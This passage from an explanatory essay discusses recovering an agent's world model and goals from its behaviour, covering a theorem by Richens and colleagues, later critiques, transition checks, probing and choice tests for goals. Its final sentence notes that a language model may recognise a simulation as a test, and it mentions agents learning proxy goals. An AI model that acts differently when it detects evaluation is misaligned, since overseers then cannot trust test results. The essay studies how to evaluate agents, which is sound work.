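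Suppose, as a simplified example, that the floor of a maze is slippery and a move to the right succeeds with an unknown probability p. The researcher gives the agent a choice between two goals, such as exactly six or exactly seven successes in nine attempts, and the agent's first move shows which it chose. Six successes are more likely than seven if p is below 0.7, and more likely than five if p is above 0.6. An agent that prefers six to both five and seven is therefore acting as if p lies between 0.6 and 0.7.

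Real agents make mistakes, so the proof allows for them. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.65, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. In experiments with 20 states, the recovered models had low average errors even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, we may not be able to learn anything about these probabilities from its choices.

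Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, so the theorem does not settle what the agent intends. Their method recovers the environment's true behaviour, which may differ from what the agent believes. To recover the agent's beliefs, a researcher has to assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model and has to know which goal it is pursuing. The method sets that goal, so it works best for agents that reliably adopt the goals they are given. That reliability is in doubt when an agent may have learned a proxy.

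The theorem doesn't resolve the medical example either. The recovered model describes what follows from the agent's own actions, and the two medical models give the same description of that. Richens and colleagues note that these probabilities do not generally determine which of two simultaneous features causes the other. Predicting what happens when someone else fixes the patient's blood pressure requires knowing which causes which.

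*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the assumption of broad competence is unrealistic. It proves that a suboptimal, memoryless, deterministic policy will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. A tester should therefore expect an agent's model to be accurate in some places and wrong in others. The result does not refute the earlier theorem, whose proof needs competence only on a small set of goals.

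One check tests an agent's model of its environment one transition at a time, such as the step that picks up a key. At a goal length of 100, its upper limit on the error is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for an earlier method. In a maze with 625 squares, an agent found a key and opened a door almost optimally when both lay at transitions that had passed the check. When they lay at transitions that had failed it, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. The check requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it, so it is practical mainly in simulators and well-measured settings.

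They also prove that when an agent performs badly, a researcher can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. If the mouse keeps walking into a dead end, it may believe there is a door there, or it may have the right map and plan badly. A researcher cannot tell which from its behaviour alone.

A probe might help by testing whether the mouse's activations represent an open square where the wall is. Researchers could then intervene to remove that representation and see whether the mouse turns back. Behaviour alone cannot provide this evidence, but the evidence depends on the probe being right, which is uncertain for the maps decoded from the navigating language model.

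### Can anyone measure a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide which goal the mouse has, and they think the problem is more than a shortage of evidence. Suppose the mouse reliably goes to the cheese. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. Each added detail defines a slightly different goal.

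Interpreting a network's internals is also difficult because different networks can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and one network may contain several. Part of the goal may also lie outside the network. A mouse that searches for something yellow is searching for cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing in its world, even though nothing in its activations distinguishes cheese from a lemon. Chalmers suggests that researchers can either include facts about the environment in the interpretation or describe only what the internal state itself distinguishes, which in this case is "something yellow". The second description is more useful to a tester because it predicts what the mouse will do if there is a lemon in the maze.

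Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job. The result is weak evidence against probing, because probes usually read activations, not weights, and researchers fit them to one network at a time, so different networks do not have to encode a goal in the same way. Running the networks on examples of both tasks would presumably have shown which task each had learned, in which case the information was in the weights and the classifiers missed it.

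The objection about detail is stronger, but it does not make every claim about goals arbitrary. A choice test can separate two proposed goals if they would lead to different actions in a situation the tester can create. Testing the mouse with a lemon can show whether its goal is cheese or something yellow, and testing it with cheese that it can reach but never eat can show whether its goal is to claim the cheese or to eat it. The possible distinctions are endless, so no series of tests will identify the mouse's goal in every detail. That much detail is unnecessary for a claim that names the alternatives and the situations, such as "in these mazes it goes to the cheese and not to the corner". Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

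Some researchers would prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals the agents have. This avoids having to define a goal, but a simulation covers only the situations its designers include, and a language model may recognise it as a test.
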